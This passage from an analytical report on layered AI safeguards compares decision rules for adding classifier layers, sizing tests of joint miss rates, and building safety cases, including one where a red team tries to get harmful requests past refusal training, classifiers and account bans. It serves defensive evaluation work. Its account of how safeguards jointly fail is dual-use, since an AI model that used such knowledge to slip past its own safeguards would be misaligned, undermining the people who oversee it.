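An operator who wants to minimise expected cost has to estimate the average numbers of misses and false alarms. If the layers err independently, together they produce 1.2 misses and about 489 false alarms, at a cost of 549, so the operator adds layer 2. If both layers are language-model judges, the operator might instead expect 7 misses, which is 70% of the worst case and within the 49% to 87% that Yang found for pairs of judges. With 396 false alarms, the middle of their range, the cost is 746, so the operator leaves layer 2 out.

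The criteria disagree because each needs a different cost per miss before layer 2 becomes worthwhile:

| Criterion | Add layer 2 if one miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| Best case | 9.9 false alarms |
| Expected cost, independent errors | 33.1 false alarms |
| Minimax regret | 39.6 false alarms |
| Expected cost, 7 misses and 396 false alarms | 66 false alarms |
| Worst case | No cost is high enough |

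With only two options, minimax regret always selects the one that would have the lower loss if the unknown difference in loss were at the midpoint of its range. Here the midpoint corresponds to 5 joint misses and 396 false alarms. Using minimax regret is therefore equivalent to assuming that midpoint, even though the criterion seems to avoid any assumption about the coupling. An operator who has reason to expect strong dependence, as with two similar judges, shouldn't use it.

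One compromise is to average an estimate with the worst case. Eslamimehr does this in SAGE to handle uncertainty about how dangerous a request is, giving the worst case a weight of ε and the estimate a weight of 1 − ε. If we apply this method to the coupling and use independence as the estimate, the cost of using both layers is (1 − ε) × 549 + ε × 995, which exceeds 698 once ε is above about one third. The operator can use ε to state how much it distrusts independence, but the separate tests don't determine the right value.

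The base rate matters as much as how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, layer 2 can prevent only a tenth as many misses but would still block about the same number of harmless requests. Under minimax regret, adding it is then the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 400 false alarms.

Some harms shouldn't enter this kind of calculation. Srivastava argues that a low expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. SAGE considers an action's other drawbacks only if the action keeps catastrophic risk below a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 10% on the joint miss rate, both layer 1 alone and the pair qualify, and layer 1 alone is preferable because it raises fewer false alarms. With a ceiling of 1%, the separate miss rates don't show that either option qualifies, so lower running costs can't justify deploying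 either.

### When a co-run test is worth its cost

A co-run test helps an operator choose between two options only if some possible result would change the choice. Suppose one miss is again as bad as 50 false alarms. The operator knows the pair would cause 396 false alarms and thinks joint miss rates of 1.2% and 7% are equally likely.

| | Joint miss rate is 1.2% | Joint miss rate is 7% | Average |
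|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 alone | 698 | 698 | 698 |
| Both layers | 456 | 746 | 601 |
| Test first, then choose the cheaper | 456 | 698 | 577 |

Without a test, the operator would add layer 2, at an average cost equivalent to 601 false alarms per 10,000 requests. A perfectly accurate test would reduce this to 577, saving 24. If the test costs as much as 5,000 false alarms, it would recover that cost after about 2.1 million requests. A real test would save somewhat less because of sampling error.

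If one miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, adding layer 2 would be the better choice at either joint miss rate, so the test wouldn't change the decision. In this example, the test can change the decision only when a miss is between 22.5 and 66 times as bad as a false alarm. A test is therefore most useful when the stakes are close to the point where the operator would change its mind, which isn't necessarily when they are highest.

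An operator that must meet a fixed target has a different reason to test. If the target t is 1%, the separate miss rates in the three-layer example can't show whether the stack meets it, so only evidence about joint misses can certify the stack. A test may still fail to certify a stack that meets the target. If the layers miss independently, the joint miss rate is 0.24%, but a test on 299 harmful items that allows no joint misses has only about a 49% chance of certifying the stack. Planning for 473 items and allowing one joint miss raises that chance to about 69%.

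The operator may be able to shorten the test by reusing earlier results. If layer 1 has already classified 500 harmful items and missed 50, only those 50 can be joint misses. The operator can run layer 2 on those 50 and layer 3 on only the ones that layer 2 also misses, which would be about six if misses are independent. In that case, the test needs about 56 new verdicts instead of 1,000, and the count of joint misses is the same. This shortcut doesn't measure the overall miss rates of layers 2 and 3, and it works only if every layer classifies the original item.

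### Which pair to test first

Anything that gets past the whole stack also gets past each pair of layers, so if one pair's joint miss rate is low enough to meet the target, the whole stack meets it too. The operator should start with the pair most likely to meet the target.

Suppose layers 1 and 2 in the running example are judges, layer 3 is a set of rules, and t is 5%. If these layers resemble Yang's, layers 1 and 3 are the better pair to test first, even though layer 3 has the highest miss rate of the three and the product baseline is lower for layers 1 and 2 (1.2%) than for layers 1 and 3 (2%). The two judges would jointly miss between 4.9% and 8.7%, and would probably fail the test. Layers 1 and 3 would jointly miss about 2% if they are nearly independent, as Yang's rule-based layer and judges seemed to be.

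This advice relies on results from fixed test items. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let an adversary search for ways past each safeguard, they found no comparable advantage for pairs with different designs. An operator who expects determined attackers therefore has less reason to prefer one pair over another and more reason to test the assembled stack by attacking it.

With t at 1%, testing pairs is unlikely to help. Even under independence, the joint miss rates of the three pairs would be 1.2%, 2% and 2.4%, all above t, so the operator should test all three layers together. A poor result for one pair doesn't justify rejecting the stack, because the third layer might catch everything the pair misses.

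### R-BED's default rule

R-BED requires the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval "unless independence is demonstrated". A developer's claim of independence isn't enough, because Srivastava treats two controls as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

R-BED doesn't treat an undecided claim as safe, and it forbids full deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is undecided. If a miss could cause such harm, an operator with t at 1% couldn't fully deploy the three-layer example on the basis of separate tests. R-BED allows restricted use for a limited period and population, but only if there is evidence that another control prevents the harm from reaching people. Opening the system to 5% of users would reduce the number of harmful requests that succeed but wouldn't lower the joint miss rate.

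An argument from Bhardwaj and colleagues supports this kind of default. If a user of their certificate forgets to state that the components ran together, the guarantee is weaker than the data could support but still valid. If the user wrongly states that they did, the guarantee may be false. Similarly, wrongly assuming dependence makes an operator too cautious about a good stack, while wrongly assuming independence can lead it to deploy a dangerous one.

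It is hard to decide what demonstrates independence. Srivastava mentions separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure as evidence. But describing how the layers differ isn't enough, given Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. Formal statistical tests can also be inadequate, since most of Yang's were too small to establish independence.

An operator can avoid this problem by counting joint misses. It needs to know only whether the joint miss rate is below the target t, not whether the layers are independent. A moderately dependent pair can meet the target, and a pair of weak layers can fail it even if they are independent.

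Nobody has yet tested the seven hypotheses that Srivastava lists for validating R-BED. One is that its rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many they consider sound. This hypothesis matters particularly for the rule about dependence, because the interval is wide, as Srivastava acknowledges, and a strict operator might therefore reject many good stacks.

### Are the bounds "right and useless"?

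Bhardwaj and colleagues write that dropping the independence assumption gives "a number that is right and useless". They mean the lower bound on how often every agent in a chain succeeds, which is often zero. The objection doesn't apply directly to guardrails, because their operators need the upper bound on how often every layer misses. In the three-layer example that bound is 10%, which would be enough for an operator who could tolerate a joint miss rate that high.

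A harder version of the objection is that the operator could have obtained the same 10% by testing only layer 1, even though it bought the other layers to do better. The bound allows for a coupling in which those layers catch nothing that layer 1 misses, which may seem too pessimistic to guide a real decision. Yang's rule-based layer and judges were far from that extreme, and an operator who always planned for it would reject them at targets they easily met.

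But some measured pairs, such as Opus and Sonnet, come close to the worst case. Someone with only separate miss rates can't tell whether a new stack resembles those pairs or the rule-based ones. The interval is wide because the evidence is weak, and replacing it with a single number wouldn't strengthen the evidence.

The interval also helps operators identify the claim their safety argument depends on. Suppose an operator claims that its three-layer stack misses at most 1% of harmful items. Testing the layers separately supports a limit of only 10%, which is layer 1's miss rate. Reaching 1% requires a further claim about dependence, that layers 2 and 3 together catch at least 90% of the items layer 1 misses. The separate miss rates can't establish this, because they are consistent with layers 2 and 3 catching all, some or none of those items.

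This claim is much more useful to examine than independence. It is weaker, because independent layers would catch 97.6% of layer 1's misses, and a stack can fall well short of that and still meet the target. It is also easy to test, since a reviewer can collect items that layer 1 misses and give them to the other layers.

By the same calculation, if layer 1's miss rate fell to 5%, the other layers would need to catch only 80% of its remaining misses. The operator would still have to remeasure the share they catch, because the improvement could change it. Yang's extra cloud rules removed only misses that the judges already caught, so the judges caught a smaller share of the rule-based layer's remaining misses.

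### Dependence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software must produce one, which puts the burden of proof on them rather than on the regulator. If AI developers had the same burden, they would have to justify any claim that their safeguards fail separately, as they would under R-BED's default.

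The report also suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. A later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says that layers can compensate for each other's flaws and protect much better together than alone. Both statements are reasonable design advice, but a safety case that claims the layers are independent needs separate evidence for that claim. A second layer compensates for the first only on items that the first misses and the second catches.

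*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect most of this evidence without estimating dependence. In its example, a developer trains an AI assistant to refuse harmful requests, places classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. A red team tries to get harmful requests past these safeguards while the developer records how long each success takes. A separate model converts the time and effort into expected harm, and the developer deploys the assistant only if the result is below a preset threshold.

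The red team attacks the refusal training and classifiers together, so any weaknesses the two safeguards share affect the result directly. The developer doesn't need to multiply separate miss rates or choose a coupling. The result also reflects the effect of repeated attempts, which a single-attempt miss rate leaves out.

Account bans are the exception because banning red-team members would interrupt the test. Instead, the developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second red team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The main test still shows whether attacks that get past the classifiers also avoid bans, so only the delay after each ban comes from separate evidence.

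Adding that delay to every attacker's time could still hide some dependence. Attackers who are good at getting past classifiers may also be quick to open new accounts, and an average delay from a different red team would then overstate how much bans slow them down. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires the separate evaluation of bans to be conservative, so the developer would need to use a delay short enough to cover attackers who are good at both.
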